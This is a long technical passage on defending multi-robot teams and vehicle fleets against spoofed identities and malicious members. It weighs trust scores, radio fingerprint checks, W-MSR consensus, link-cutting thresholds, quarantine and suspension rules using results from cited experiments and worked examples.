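Cavorsi and colleagues tested both methods with small vehicles on a model road network. The vehicles drove between two points 4.5 metres apart, choosing among four routes built from six road segments. The station heard from 11 robots: five legitimate, three malicious and three invented by the malicious ones. A segment counted as congested if it held two or more robots. The legitimate robots judged congestion from positions blurred to imitate GPS. The attackers knew the truth and reported the opposite 99% of the time. The trust observations came from real Wi-Fi signals.

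During the 15-minute experiment, the station made 30 decisions a second for each segment with at least one robot on it, for a total of 61,233. Only legitimate robots reported in 29.9% of these decisions, only malicious robots in 28.1%, and both kinds in the rest.

| How the station decides | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Knows which robots are legitimate | 19.5% |
| A-GLRT | 29.0% |
| Two-stage approach | 30.5% |
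| Drops robots that disagreed with its decisions, over ten reports | 48.7% |
| Drops robots that disagreed with its decision, over one report | 50.8% |
| Believes everyone | 52.0% |

Both methods made far fewer errors than believing every robot. But a station that ignored the robots and always answered "no traffic" would have been wrong only about 36% of the time, the share of congested cases in a preliminary run. The two methods had error rates five to seven percentage points below this, while believing every robot did much worse. Even when the station knew exactly which robots were legitimate, its error rate was 19.5%. Probably about half of these errors came from segments where only attackers reported, so the station had to guess.

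The results are less precise than the number of decisions suggests, because at 30 decisions a second, consecutive decisions concern nearly the same cars in nearly the same places. The gap of 1.5 points between the two methods could easily be chance in a single run with 11 robots. Simulations with ten robots and 1,000 trials for each share of attackers also favoured A-GLRT, and both methods still worked well when most of the robots were attackers.

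A-GLRT also assumes that the attackers' answers are independent. That is a strange assumption for a Sybil attack, in which one robot can write the answers for all its identities and could coordinate them to support a false explanation.

### When a vote removes a legitimate robot

If a station judges robots by whether they agreed with its decisions, it will distrust the honest ones whenever attackers control those decisions. In the traffic experiment, the methods that dropped disagreeing robots were hardly better than believing every robot.

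Crowd vetting avoids that problem by choosing its voters by their radio signals, but hidden adversaries can still use it to accuse a legitimate robot. A robot that links two parts of a team is the most exposed, because few others can hear both it and its neighbour. Suppose A has heard J thousands of times and is rightly sure that J is legitimate, and no other legitimate robot can hear both. J then has two votes in its favour, A's and its own. Three hidden adversaries that can hear both can outvote them, and A will then drop J, although it would have kept the link if it had relied on its own evidence.

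Voting also amplifies errors that honest robots share. If J is wrong about its own position, its signal comes from the wrong direction for nearly every listener. If each of five honest neighbours has only a 40% chance of judging J correctly, the majority is right only 32% of the time, so asking more of them makes a false detection more likely. A second opinion therefore helps a robot that is in a bad spot for one listener, but harms one with a faulty position estimate.

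Robots that share opinions therefore lose the guarantee that their own verdicts eventually become and stay correct if their observations are right on average. A vote reaches a verdict sooner, but more evidence will not correct it if the accusers outnumber the honest witnesses. A robot could follow the vote until it has observed a neighbour enough to rely on its own record. Crowd vetting instead applies the same majority rule regardless of how much evidence a robot has collected itself.

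## Deciding when to cut a link: the cost of losing a legitimate partner

Once a robot has evidence about a neighbour, either its own or from other robots, it must decide whether to keep or cut the link. The better choice depends on how much harm would come from keeping a fake neighbour and from cutting off a legitimate one.

### Weighing the two losses

Let p be the probability that the neighbour is fake, C_cut the loss from dropping a legitimate partner and C_keep the loss from keeping a fake. A robot that cuts the link loses C_cut if the neighbour was legitimate, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × C_cut. If it keeps the link, its expected loss is p × C_keep. Cutting is therefore right when

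p > C_cut ÷ (C_cut + C_keep)

If losing a legitimate partner is as bad as keeping a fake, the robot should cut the link when the neighbour is more than 50% likely to be fake. Losing the partner may be ten times as bad if the neighbour is the only relay to half the team and a fake could do little more than add one false reading to a long list. The robot should then cut only above 10/11, or 91%. Keeping a fake may be ten times as bad if the neighbour is one of many that supply a flock's heading and a fake could steer the flock into a wall. The threshold is then 1/11, or 9%.

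The accumulated-trust rule does not account for these costs, because it drops a neighbour whenever β is below zero. In the simulations by Ballotta and colleagues, it would make vehicles ignore about 35% of their legitimate neighbours after the first message. A designer can reduce these losses by lowering the threshold. If the robot cut a link only when β fell below −2, and observations were independent, the chance that it would ever drop a given legitimate neighbour would be under 0.4%. But a malicious newcomer would keep its influence for about 30 messages, or three seconds at ten messages a second.

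### How common fakes are

The probability p depends on the evidence and on how many fakes the team already has. In tests by Gil and colleagues against a stationary attacker, the fingerprint check caught 96.3% of fakes and flagged 3.0% of legitimate clients. Even with the same detection rates, p can be very different in two teams if one has a much larger share of fakes.

| Team | Legitimate members flagged | Fakes flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
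|---|---|---|---|
| 100 legitimate, 2 fake | 3.0 | 1.9 | 39% |
| 10 legitimate, 9 fake | 0.3 | 8.7 | 97% |

In the large team, most flags fall on legitimate members because there are so many of them. A robot there should cut a link after a single flag if keeping a fake is ten times as bad as losing a partner, but not if losing a partner is ten times as bad as keeping a fake. In the small team, a robot should cut the link in both cases.

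A second measurement helps a lot if its errors are independent of those in the first. In the large team, a second flag raises the probability that the partner is fake from 39% to 95%, while a clean result lowers it to about 2%. Either result is enough to decide whether to cut the link, even if one kind of mistake is ten times worse than the other. The robot should move before it measures again, because an error caused by the robots' positions would probably repeat.

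A robot does not know in advance how many fakes there are, but it can estimate their share from the number of flags:

share of fakes = (share of members flagged − 0.03) ÷ (0.963 − 0.03)

If the check flags 9 of 19 members, the estimated share of fake members is 48%. If it flags 5 of 102, the estimate is 2%. If it flags 3 of 102, the estimate is zero, because errors alone would produce that many flags. The estimate is rough in small teams, and it will be wrong if the check's error rates differ from those in the tests.

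Better admission checks also make each later flag less likely to be correct. If certificates already keep out nearly all fakes, most of the members the radio check flags will be legitimate, so the team should ask for more evidence before cutting them off.

The same problem affects detectors that check movement instead of radio signals. Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel (2025), in *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems*, built a detector for swarms that spread out to watch an area. They trained a neural network on simulations of normal robots only, so that it estimates how likely a movement is given the shape of the area and the positions of the other robots. The detector caught at least 80% of each kind of hostile robot while flagging fewer than 5% of normal ones, and experiments with real robots gave similar results. Even so, if one robot in 51 were hostile and the detector performed exactly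 at these limits, only 24% of the robots it flagged would be hostile.

### What a team loses with a partner

In a team that pools measurements, losing one legitimate robot often does little harm. If ten robots measure the same thing with independent errors of the same size, dropping one increases the typical error of their average by 5%. If there are only two robots, dropping one increases it by 41%. If only one robot has seen something important, ignoring it means the team loses that information entirely.

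Even a brief mistake can have a lasting effect on consensus. Suppose the four robots with headings of 10, 12, 14 and 16 degrees average their headings, but in the first round the robot at 10 degrees ignores the one at 16. It moves to 12 degrees while the others move to 13. If all the robots trust each other from then on, the team settles on 12.75 degrees instead of 13, although no attacker was present. Ballotta and colleagues derive a general bound on this error, which grows with the time until the last wrong verdict.

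When robots covering an area ignore one of their team, they spread into its space. In the swarms that Wenger and colleagues study, each robot watches the points that are closer to it than to any other robot. Five such robots can divide a 100-metre corridor so that no point is more than 10 metres from one of them. If four of them ignore the fifth, they space themselves as though it did not exist, which leaves some points 12.5 metres from the nearest of the four. The ignored robot now mostly watches ground that the other four watch too. They could also hit it if they rely on position messages to avoid collisions.

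In deliveries, rejecting a real client can be much worse than accepting a fake one. Gil and colleagues had a drone serve eight reported clients, of which only two were real, returning to its depot after each visit. The drone flew an average of 41.78 metres to visit all eight and 10.91 metres to visit only the real ones, so each false address wasted about 5 metres. A wrongly rejected client gets no parcel, which is serious if the parcel is disaster relief. With the fingerprint check, the drone flew 12.05 metres on average, but path length is an incomplete measure because skipping a real client also shortens the route. Gil and colleagues point out that errors can do more damage in tasks that require such a yes-or-no choice than in tasks where a robot can give a suspect partial weight.

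### Links that hold a team together

Losing a link matters most when the team has no other route. Suppose 20 robots stand in a line and each hears only the robots next to it. There are 19 links, and the team stays whole only if it keeps them all. If it wrongly cuts each link with probability 3%, independently of the others, the chance of a split is

1 − 0.97¹⁹ = 44%

If the robots at the two ends of a link judge each other separately, and either can break it, the chance rises to 69%.

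Joining the two ends of the line to make a ring adds one link, and the team then splits only if it cuts at least two of the 20 links. With one judgement per link, the chance of a split falls to 12%. Halving the false detection rate instead would help less, leaving the line with a 25% chance of splitting.

Ballotta and colleagues simulated two merging platoons with no spare links, so losing any link between legitimate vehicles would divide the team. Only one link joined the two platoons. If that link were lost, each platoon would settle on its own speed, although the vehicles need a common speed to merge.

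In the simulations, the vehicles almost certainly broke at least one link after the first message, because so many first observations were misleading. They could still agree because each vehicle reconsidered its verdict after every message and restored links it had broken. If the cuts had been permanent, the platoons would probably never have merged.

Before cutting a link, a robot should check whether it is a bridge, meaning the only connection between two parts of the team. Fakes make this harder because they also appear to connect robots. Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues give an example with 12 real robots and two fakes. Robot 4 seems to have three separate routes to robot 1, but two of them run through the fakes. Without the fakes, some robots have only two separate routes to robot 1. The three existing defences against false information that they examined, including W-MSR, each seemed able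 to withstand one attacker in this network, but none could.

They also simulated random networks of 20 legitimate robots and 0 to 20 fakes, with 1,000 runs for each number of fakes. They measured algebraic connectivity, which is zero if a network is in separate pieces and equals the number of robots if every robot hears every other. They calculated it for the network as the robots saw it and again without the fakes. On average, the fakes made the network look better connected than it was.

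A fake identity can make a team look much better connected than it is. A line of 20 robots has an algebraic connectivity of about 0.025. If an attacker adds one fake identity that all 20 robots can hear, the apparent value rises to 1.025, more than 40 times as high, but the real robots are still in a line. A robot that relied on this value might cut a neighbour, thinking that the team had plenty of other routes.

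Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues propose that the robots map the network after vetting one another. Each robot broadcasts the list of neighbours it trusts, and the others pass the lists on until all have the whole map. A robot can then remove a link from its copy to check whether the map splits into disconnected parts. If the robots have wrongly rejected a legitimate member, its links will be missing from the map, and another link may look like a bridge when it is not.

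### A fleet with no vehicles to spare

A vehicle can also matter because the team needs its work. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (Francos, Garces and colleagues, August 2026) simulates a fleet of driverless taxis in San Francisco's financial district. The road network had 1,026 intersections, and demand came from records of real taxi trips. Each run covered two days in one-minute steps, and the results are averages over 100 samples of demand. In most experiments the fleet had 35 honest vehicles, the smallest number in an earlier stable setup.

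A central planner assigned passengers to vehicles and could reassign them until pickup. The attackers falsely reported that they were at a passenger's pickup point, received the job and never came. They favoured passengers whom an honest vehicle was about to reach. To avoid suspicion, they limited the distance between their reported and true positions to either 10% or 50% of the longest trip across the network. Each attacker had one fixed identity, so this was not a Sybil attack, but the decision about whether to remove a vehicle is the same.

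The monitor judged each vehicle by a trust score for each reported position, calibrated on recordings of real GPS attacks and averaged over 67 minutes, and by a record of completed and failed pickups. If either was bad enough, the monitor classified the vehicle as hostile and removed it permanently. It classified a vehicle as cooperative only if both were good. Any other vehicle was a suspect and stayed in service while the monitor collected more evidence.

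Without the monitor, a single attacker destabilised the fleet, and waiting and cancelled requests kept accumulating. When the monitor used both the pickup record and the position scores, it left the fewest attackers in service, gave the lowest cost and wrongly removed few honest vehicles. Using the pickup record alone led to no false removals, so the errors presumably came from the position scores.

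Removing the attackers did not always repair the damage. Francos and colleagues also tested a planner that simulates the next minutes before each decision, assuming that every vehicle will follow its orders. Its forecasts were wrong while attackers remained. After the monitor had removed them, the planner could still fail to clear the backlog when it looked ten minutes ahead, but it recovered when it looked 20 minutes ahead. With 49 honest vehicles and one attacker, the planner looking 30 minutes ahead did better than the standard planner with the same monitor.

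Francos and colleagues warn that wrongly removing honest vehicles can itself make service worse, particularly when the fleet is close to its minimum capacity. Their experiments support this only indirectly. The monitor removed no honest vehicles in the main comparison of planners, so that comparison does not measure the damage, but the results with 49 vehicles show that spare capacity helps a fleet recover.

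An example shows why the minimum matters. Suppose each vehicle serves four requests an hour and 138 arrive. A fleet of 35 can serve 140. After one false removal it can serve only 136, so two requests an hour go unserved, or 96 over two days if demand stays the same. A fleet of 49 could still serve 192 an hour after losing a vehicle. In the cost rule, C_cut is therefore much larger for the small fleet, and the same evidence could justify removing a vehicle from the large fleet but not from the small one.

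Wrongful removals also accumulate when removal is permanent. Two days contain 43 periods of 67 minutes. If each honest vehicle had a 0.1% chance of being wrongly removed in each period, a fleet of 35 would have a 78% chance of losing at least one over the two days.

### Making honest members look fake

The false detections discussed so far were accidental, but an attacker can also cause them. If a strict rule removes anyone who looks suspicious, the attacker can make legitimate members look suspicious and get them removed, without tampering with the team's messages.

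In open air, an attacker can deceive a radio check by driving into line with its victim and the listener. If the listener is 12 metres away, the attacker has to stay within about 60 centimetres of the line between listener and victim. A second listener in another direction makes this much harder, because the attacker would have to stay almost at the victim's position to deceive both.

An attacker can make methods that compare signal strength less reliable just by varying its transmission power. At the error rates that Gil and colleagues measured, a flag from such a method in a team with 10 legitimate and 9 fake identities would be right 89% of the time if the attacker kept its power steady, but only 71% of the time if it varied its power. A robot that assumes 89% when the attacker is varying its power will cut off too many legitimate partners.

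The taxi monitor could penalise honest vehicles for the attackers' behaviour. Suppose an honest vehicle is due to collect a passenger at 10:05. At 10:03 an attacker reports that it is already there and takes over the job, and at 10:12 the request expires. The monitor's formula gives the attacker two penalties, but it also gives the honest vehicle one, because that vehicle had been due to arrive before the request expired and did not make the pickup.

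The monitor allows this because its threshold is lenient. Each vehicle starts with a neutral record, and pickup evidence can lead to its removal only after at least 32 penalties, plus nine more for each pickup it has completed. To get an honest vehicle removed, an attacker would have to spoil more than nine jobs for every one the vehicle finished. If the monitor instead removed any vehicle whose failures outnumbered its successes, spoiling just over one job per completed pickup would eventually be enough.

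An attacker could also deceive an honest vehicle's GPS receiver from outside. The vehicle would then report a false position, and a monitor that checked that position against an independent source could permanently remove the vehicle. Francos and colleagues assume that honest vehicles always report their true positions, so their experiments do not cover this attack.

Hostile robots can change honest ones' movements too. In the swarms studied by Wenger and colleagues, a robot that drives towards a spot pushes the others away from it. A detector that uses a fixed definition of normal movement might flag the honest robots that moved away. Their detector avoids some of these false detections by assessing each movement based on where the other robots are at that moment.

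*Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) describes a blocklist that limits the damage from false accusations. Robots sign their accusations and pass them on until every robot has them. The design assumes that honest robots never accuse each other, so at least one of the two robots in every accusation is malicious. Each robot then finds the largest possible set of accusations in which no robot appears twice, and blocks both the accuser and the accused in each of those accusations.

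Every such pair contains an attacker, and each attacker can be in only one pair, so there can't be more pairs than attackers, and the team blocks at most one honest robot per attacker. If one attacker accuses ten honest robots, only one of those accusations can be in the set, so the team blocks the attacker and one honest robot.

In their example, seven robots look for a target, and two of them report false sightings. The accusations lead the team to block the two liars and two honest robots, including one that had seen the real target. The team loses the honest robots' observations, which is serious, but these robots keep moving towards the target and forwarding messages from others, so the connections that run through them remain. Signatures prevent relays from altering the messages, but a malicious relay can still fail to pass them on.

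The guarantee depends on a central authority that gives each robot one identity. If an attacker could invent ten names and use them to accuse ten honest robots, it could get all ten blocked. The guarantee also fails if honest robots make mistakes. If ten honest robots all judged one another with a 3% false detection rate, they would make 90 judgements and, on average, two or three false accusations, each of which could block two honest robots.

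### Permanent removal, temporary removal and readmission

A robot that keeps a neighbour can still cut the link at the next check, but it cannot undo a permanent removal, so permanent removal needs much stronger evidence. Suppose a fake and a missing partner do equal harm per minute, a mission has eight hours left, and the next check is in five minutes. Permanently removing a legitimate partner causes 480 minutes of harm, while keeping a fake until the next check causes five. By the cost rule, the robot should remove the neighbour permanently only if it is about 99% sure that the neighbour is fake. For a five-minute suspension, either mistake causes five minutes of harm, so the threshold is 50%.

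But suspensions give a fake repeated chances. The table assumes an eight-hour mission in which the robot needs ten seconds to recognise a fake each time it returns. In the last row, each suspension is twice as long as the one before.

| Rule | Time a fake has influence | Time lost by a legitimate member after one false detection |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent removal | 10 seconds | Rest of the mission |
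| Five-minute suspensions | 15.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Suspensions that double from five minutes | 70 seconds | 5 minutes |

Doubling the suspension after each detection gives most of the protection of permanent removal and does little harm to a member that the robot misjudges once. It works less well for a member with a persistent fault, such as a wrong estimate of its own position, because the robot would keep flagging it and soon suspend it for hours.

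All three rules assume that the fake has to keep its name. An attacker that can invent identities freely returns at once under another name instead of waiting out a suspension. A legitimate robot with one certificate cannot do that, so in an open team permanent removal mainly hurts honest members. Where an authority certifies each robot only once, removal also hurts the attacker, because it cannot get a new name.

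A robot can readmit a neighbour only if it can still collect evidence about that neighbour after cutting the link. Radio checks make this easy, because the robot can ignore a neighbour's messages and still measure the signal that carries them. The accumulated-trust rule readmits a neighbour in this way as soon as β returns to zero, and crowd vetting can do so whenever the robots repeat the vote.

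Once a member is removed, its behaviour can no longer provide evidence about it. A taxi that gets no passengers, for example, cannot complete pickups to improve its record. Francos and colleagues list temporary quarantine and return after further evidence as alternatives to the permanent removal they used, but they tested neither. A fleet could let a removed taxi take trips for which another vehicle is ready as a backup, so that it can qualify to return without leaving passengers stranded if it fails.

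If a team uses the same threshold to remove and readmit members, a borderline member can drop in and out repeatedly. The taxi monitor already has two thresholds for its position score, about 0.67 for hostile and 0.76 for cooperative. A team could remove a member when its score falls below the lower threshold and readmit it only when the score rises above the higher one. A wider gap causes fewer reversals but keeps a wrongly removed member out for longer.

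## Reducing a suspect's influence without cutting the link

A robot that is unsure about a neighbour can often reduce that neighbour's influence instead of removing it entirely by cutting the link. Many tasks combine quantities, such as positions or speeds, and the robot can give less weight to the ones it doubts.

### Weighting each member by its trust score

Gil and colleagues applied this idea to service robots that spread out to stay near their clients. Each reported client adds a hill of importance to a map of the room. The hill is 1 high at the reported position, 0.61 high a metre away and 0.14 high two metres away. Each server robot takes the part of the room that is closer to it than to any other server and moves to the centre of mass of the importance there. Spoofed clients add hills too and pull the servers towards them, so Gil and colleagues multiply each hill by the client's trust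 observation:

importance = α₁ × hill₁ + α₂ × hill₂ + α₃ × hill₃ + …

With a single server in a corridor, this means parking at the weighted average of the clients' positions. Suppose three real clients stand at 1, 2 and 3 metres, and an attacker invents six more at 9 metres. The server should park at 2 metres, but without weights it parks at 6.7. If the real clients have weights of 0.9 and the fakes 0.01, it parks at 2.15.

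Gil and colleagues tested the weights with two quadrotors as servers in a 10 by 8 metre room. The layout they illustrate had two legitimate clients and six spoofed ones. Each server's ideal position was the one it would have chosen if it had known which clients were fake. Over 12 runs, the servers ended up an average of 3.77 metres from their ideal positions without a defence and 0.02 metres with the weights.

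The weights suppress fakes so strongly partly because the formula for α includes one factor for every other client, so each new fake name lowers the scores of the others. If an attacker's names have a similarity of 0.97 with one another and an honesty score of 0.9, each of two names gets an α of 0.027, and each of six gets about 0.00000002. Adding names therefore reduces the attacker's total influence.

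The experiment provides less evidence about legitimate clients that score badly. If every run had two legitimate clients, the experiment produced only 24 scores for them, and with a false detection rate of 3% there is a 48% chance of seeing no false detections in 24 scores. The servers also computed the scores only once, at the start.

In principle, though, weights should reduce the effect of such errors. Suppose there are no fakes in the corridor, but the client at 1 metre scores 0.4 while the other two score 0.9. A server that drops every client below 0.5 parks at 2.5 metres, 50 cm from the right place. A server that uses the scores as weights parks at 2.23 metres, 23 cm from the right place.

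Weighting clients can also work worse than cutting them off. If weak measurements give each of three real clients a weight of 0.6 and each of six fakes 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 removes only the fakes, and the server parks at 2 metres. With weights it parks at 6 metres, because the fakes' total weight is 2.4 and the real clients' is 1.8. A robot with weak measurements should therefore collect several before it sets the weights, and base the weights on how likely each client is to be legitimate.

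### Tasks that need a yes or no

A delivery drone cannot act on partial trust, because it must either visit a client or skip it. In the delivery test, where six of eight reported clients were fake, Gil and colleagues therefore had the drone visit only clients with an α above 0.5. They compared this rule with a filter based on signal strength across ten random layouts.

| How the drone chose its clients | Average path |
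|---|---|
| Visited every reported client | 41.78 m |
| Filtered by signal strength | 20.92 m |
| Filtered by spatial fingerprint | 12.05 m |
| Knew which clients were real | 10.91 m |

When the drone skipped no real clients, it visited about two false addresses per run with the signal-strength filter and one every four or five runs with the fingerprint filter.

Errors do more harm in the delivery task because a small change in the score can change the outcome. A real client gets its parcel if it scores 0.51 and nothing if it scores 0.49. In the coverage task, the same difference would hardly move a server. If ten real clients each have a 90% chance of passing the filter, on average one of them gets no parcel. A coverage server that gives all ten a weight of 0.9 parks where it would with full weights, because scaling every weight equally doesn't change the weighted average.

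Gil and colleagues prove bounds on the expected error for both tasks, so the tasks differ mainly in the worst case. A designer can still choose which error to risk by moving the threshold. If a missed relief parcel is much worse than a wasted trip, then under the cost rule for cutting links, the drone would visit clients that score well below 0.5.

### Discarding extreme values

The weights depend on a trust score for each member, but the W-MSR algorithm needs no scores. To withstand F liars, each robot ignores up to F of the highest values above its own and up to F of the lowest values below it. Earlier algorithms discarded the highest and lowest values, which could include the robot's own. As LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, W-MSR always keeps the robot's own value, the only one it knows to be honest.

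With at most F liars, no honest robot can move outside the range of the honest members' values. If it kept a value higher than every honest one, the F values it discarded from the top would be at least as high, so they would also come from liars. That would make F + 1 liars, one more than the limit.

Robots can stay in the range and still not agree, because they may discard the honest values they need. This happens in the network whose two halves stay at 0 and 1 forever. LeBlanc and colleagues show that it can happen even in a network that is well connected by the usual measure. With F = 2, it happens among eight robots whose network would split only after losing five of them.

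LeBlanc and colleagues proved that the robots are certain to agree despite F malicious members if and only if the network is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust. To define this property, call a robot well informed if it has at least F + 1 neighbours outside its own group. The network is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust if, for any two groups that do not overlap, every robot in one of them is well informed or the two together contain at least F + 1 well-informed robots. A well-informed robot can discard only F values on each side of its own, so outside information can reach it. If there are F + 1 such robots, at least one of them is honest.

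If everyone hears everyone, a team needs at least 2F + 1 members to withstand F liars, according to Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness*. Saulnier and colleagues require 4F + 1, which protects against liars that send different values to different teammates. That number follows from a stricter condition in *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017), called (2F + 1)-robustness. A liar that broadcasts by radio usually sends everyone the same value, so withstanding six such liars takes seven honest robots instead of 19.

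Teams in which some robots cannot hear each other need many links. To withstand F liars, every member needs at least F + 1 neighbours, so a line of robots cannot withstand even one. Lee and Panagou looked for the networks that withstand the most malicious members with the fewest links. They found that a team of nine can withstand four only if at least six of the nine all hear one another. Checking whether a given network is robust enough is coNP-complete, so no known method stays fast for large teams. The guarantee for moving teams in *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) also requires the network to stay robust enough at all times, even though links come and go as the robots move.

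If a robot wrongly cuts a link in a network that has only the links it needs to withstand the maximum number of liars, the team can no longer withstand that many.

Discarding extremes also deprives the team of unusual but true information. Suppose three robots propose headings of 10, 12 and 14 degrees, and a fourth, which has seen an obstacle, proposes 24. The average is 15, but with F = 1 and no attacker, the other three discard the 24 in the first round and the team settles on 13. The fourth robot keeps its links, but its warning has no effect on the final heading.

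### Adding a fingerprint check

The limit F applies to identities, so an attacker can exceed it by inventing more. *Spoof Resilient Coordination for Distributed Multi-Robot Systems* (Renganathan and Summers, 2017) simulated seven robots in a network that could withstand one liar. A malicious robot constantly sent the value 300. With W-MSR, the six honest robots agreed on a value within the range of their own values. When the attacker added one spoofed identity, all six converged to 300.

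Renganathan, Fathian and colleagues (2021), in *Spoof Resilient Coordination in Distributed and Robust Robotic Networks*, proved a general version. In any network that withstands F liars but not F + 1, an attacker in the right position can defeat W-MSR by inventing F identities, and sometimes fewer are enough.

Both papers add a radio check before the averaging. Each robot describes a neighbour's signal by a list of features, such as its direction and time of arrival, and compares every pair of neighbours:

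similarity = 1 ÷ (1 + distance between the two fingerprints)

A neighbour's score is the product of (1 − similarity) over all the other neighbours. The robot ignores neighbours whose scores are at or below a threshold and applies W-MSR to the rest. The radio check removes identities that share a transmitter, and W-MSR's trimming limits malicious robots that use only one identity. If the fingerprints contain no noise and the network is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust, the honest robots agree safely no matter how many identities the attackers invent.

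The similarity formula falls slowly with distance, and an attacker could exploit this. Suppose an honest robot's fingerprint is at a distance of 9 from every other, so each comparison multiplies its score by 0.9. With six other neighbours its score is 0.53. If an attacker adds 20 spoofed identities, the score falls to 0.06, and a robot with a fixed threshold of 0.3 would reject the honest robot. The 2021 paper avoids this with a threshold that falls as the number of neighbours grows:

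threshold = (1 − 1 ÷ D)ᴺ

Here D is the smallest distance between the fingerprints of two separate robots, and N is the largest number of neighbours any robot has. N must count the spoofed identities for this to work.

Noise can cause a legitimate robot to be flagged or a fake one to be missed. The 2017 paper measured the effect of these errors only in simulation. The attacker pulled the result further when detection was later or less reliable, and did more harm when it had more links. The 2021 paper adds a bound on the probability of an error, covering cases in which a legitimate robot's fingerprint is too close to that of a malicious robot or a spoofed identity, or closer than two identities on one transmitter are to each other.

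The true distribution of the noise is usually unknown, so Renganathan and colleagues assume only its average and spread and compute the worst case over all distributions that fit. Suppose a legitimate robot and an attacker are 10 degrees apart, the measured difference has a typical error of 1 degree, and the listener treats signals within 3 degrees of each other as coming from one transmitter. The listener would mistake the two for one only if the measurement were off by at least 7 degrees, or seven times its typical error. The worst-case probability of that is 2%, compared with about one in a trillion if the noise is normally distributed.

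The bound applies to one comparison at one moment. If a listener compares each of ten legitimate robots with an attacker and two spoofed identities, it makes 30 comparisons, and the bounds add up to a maximum 60% chance of at least one error. Renganathan and colleagues leave errors that persist over time to future work.

Another test of the method used seven small rolling robots that had to form a hexagon. One was malicious and used a single spoofed identity. The honest robots isolated the attack. However, one computer ran everything and tracked the robots with a webcam, so the experiment tested formation control more than the recognition of real radio signals.

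Renganathan and Summers also show that a team can undo some of the damage from a late detection if the robots store the messages they receive. Suppose the four robots with headings of 10, 12, 14 and 16 degrees trust an attacker at 40 for one round and move to 18.4. Each can then subtract the attacker's share, 40 ÷ 5 = 8, and multiply the remaining 10.4 by 5/4 to get 13, the average without the attacker. This becomes harder after several rounds, because the attacker's value has also reached each robot through its neighbours. In their simulation, the team recovered after a delay of seven rounds, but Renganathan and Summers warn that the bookkeeping takes memory and may be cumbersome in complicated networks.

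### Relying on neighbours gradually

A robot can avoid most of this repair if it never lets go of its starting value while its evidence is weak. Ballotta and colleagues use this rule:

new value = λ × own starting value + (1 − λ) × average of own current value and trusted neighbours' values

As before, the robot trusts a neighbour while its accumulated trust is zero or more. The weight λ starts high and shrinks towards zero:

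λ = 0.9 × e^(−γt)

Here t is the number of rounds so far, and γ sets how fast λ decays. With γ = 0.015, λ halves about every 46 rounds. An observation window is a special case in which λ is 1 until the window closes and 0 afterwards.

Suppose the robot at 10 degrees trusts the attacker at 40 in the first round. The average of all five values is 18.4, but the robot moves only to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 18.4 = 10.84 degrees. Later updates also give weight to its starting value, so the error fades once the robot stops trusting the attacker. The table shows the final error if all four robots trust the attacker in exactly one round.

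| Round of the mistake | Error with a 200-round window | Error with a decaying weight (γ = 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0° | Practically 0° |
| 200 | 5.4° | 0.3° |
| 250 | 5.4° | 1.3° |
| 300 | 5.4° | 2.8° |

The effect of a false detection fades in the same way. If the robot at 10 degrees ignores the one at 16 in the first round, the team still ends up very close to 13 degrees. Under plain averaging, the same mistake would leave it at 12.75.

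The robots take longer to agree this way. In this team, the headings differ by less than 0.1 degrees only after about 266 rounds, or 27 seconds at ten messages a second. With the window, the robots would agree as soon as it closed, after 200 rounds, because they all hear one another. Doubling γ cuts the 266 rounds to 133, but a mistake in round 100 then leaves an error of 1.2 degrees. Ballotta and colleagues prove that robots eventually agree for any λ that shrinks to zero, provided that their observations are right on average and the honest robots' own network allows agreement. If λ stays constant, they generally never agree completely.

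Ballotta and colleagues compared the rule with a window in their simulation of two merging platoons with no spare links and ten malicious vehicles. Each honest vehicle heard from two honest and two malicious ones. W-MSR could not guarantee agreement, because withstanding ten malicious vehicles would require every vehicle to have at least 11 neighbours. The table gives the results of 1,000 runs. A run again counts as failed if it ended more than 0.1 from the nominal consensus.

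| Method | Average error, all runs | Average error, failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| 200-step window | 0.14 | 4.1 |
| Decaying weight, γ = 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.58 |

Ballotta and colleagues chose γ so that the two methods failed about equally often, but the failures with the decaying weight were about seven times smaller. They found γ by trying many values in the same simulation, which a designer could not do for an unknown attack on a real road.

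They also tried weights that shrink as a power of time instead of exponentially. Every version let a designer trade speed for accuracy, but exponential decay gave the best combinations. This fits the theory, because the bound on the probability of misjudging a neighbour also shrinks exponentially.

The main limitation Ballotta and colleagues state is that someone has to choose λ in advance for the whole team, without knowing how good the trust observations will be. They had proved in earlier work that if each robot adjusts its own λ, the team misses the nominal consensus even without attackers. If the robots used their neighbours' messages to adjust λ, an attacker could also influence it. Ballotta and colleagues assume perfect communication, and say that delays, lost messages and changing links would each need a dedicated design.

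The set of attackers is also fixed from the start. By round 600, λ is about 0.0001, so if a spoofed identity first appeared then and all four robots trusted it for one round, it would move the heading by almost the full 5.4 degrees. Restarting λ when a newcomer appears would restore the protection, but an attacker could then keep the team from agreeing by creating a new fake identity every few seconds.

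### Storing data until a member is confirmed

Maps need a different approach, because a drone cannot usefully average reports of a wall that may not exist. Mahesh and colleagues tested two ways to handle map data from teammates that a drone does not yet trust. In the first, the drone still goes to check areas that only those teammates have reported, but at a lower priority. In the second, called quarantine, it stores a teammate's data but does not use it until the teammate passes the body check, which requires the drone to see the teammate itself or receive reports from two drones that it has seen.

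Without an attacker, drones explored 90% of a map in almost the same time under the two rules, 153 and 155 seconds. When fakes sent plausible scans, exploration took 164 seconds under the quarantine. It took 213 under the lower-priority rule because drones kept flying to check what the fakes had reported. The lower-priority rule also left 1,100 to 1,800 wrong cells (cubes with 20 cm sides) in a typical honest drone's map, while the quarantine left about 60, as many as in a team without an attacker.

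Quarantine does little harm to a legitimate newcomer, because its earlier data becomes usable as soon as it passes the body check. Quarantine works less well against two compromised drones, which can probably vouch for each other's fakes. When two such drones ran four fakes each, about 1,400 wrong cells remained in a typical map.

Each drone also decides for itself whom to reject, which limits the harm of a false detection. A drone wrongly revoked an honest teammate in two cases, both in 16-drone teams. Each time, the other 13 honest drones kept trusting the victim, and its data disappeared from only one drone's map.

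## Members with genuine identities that send false information

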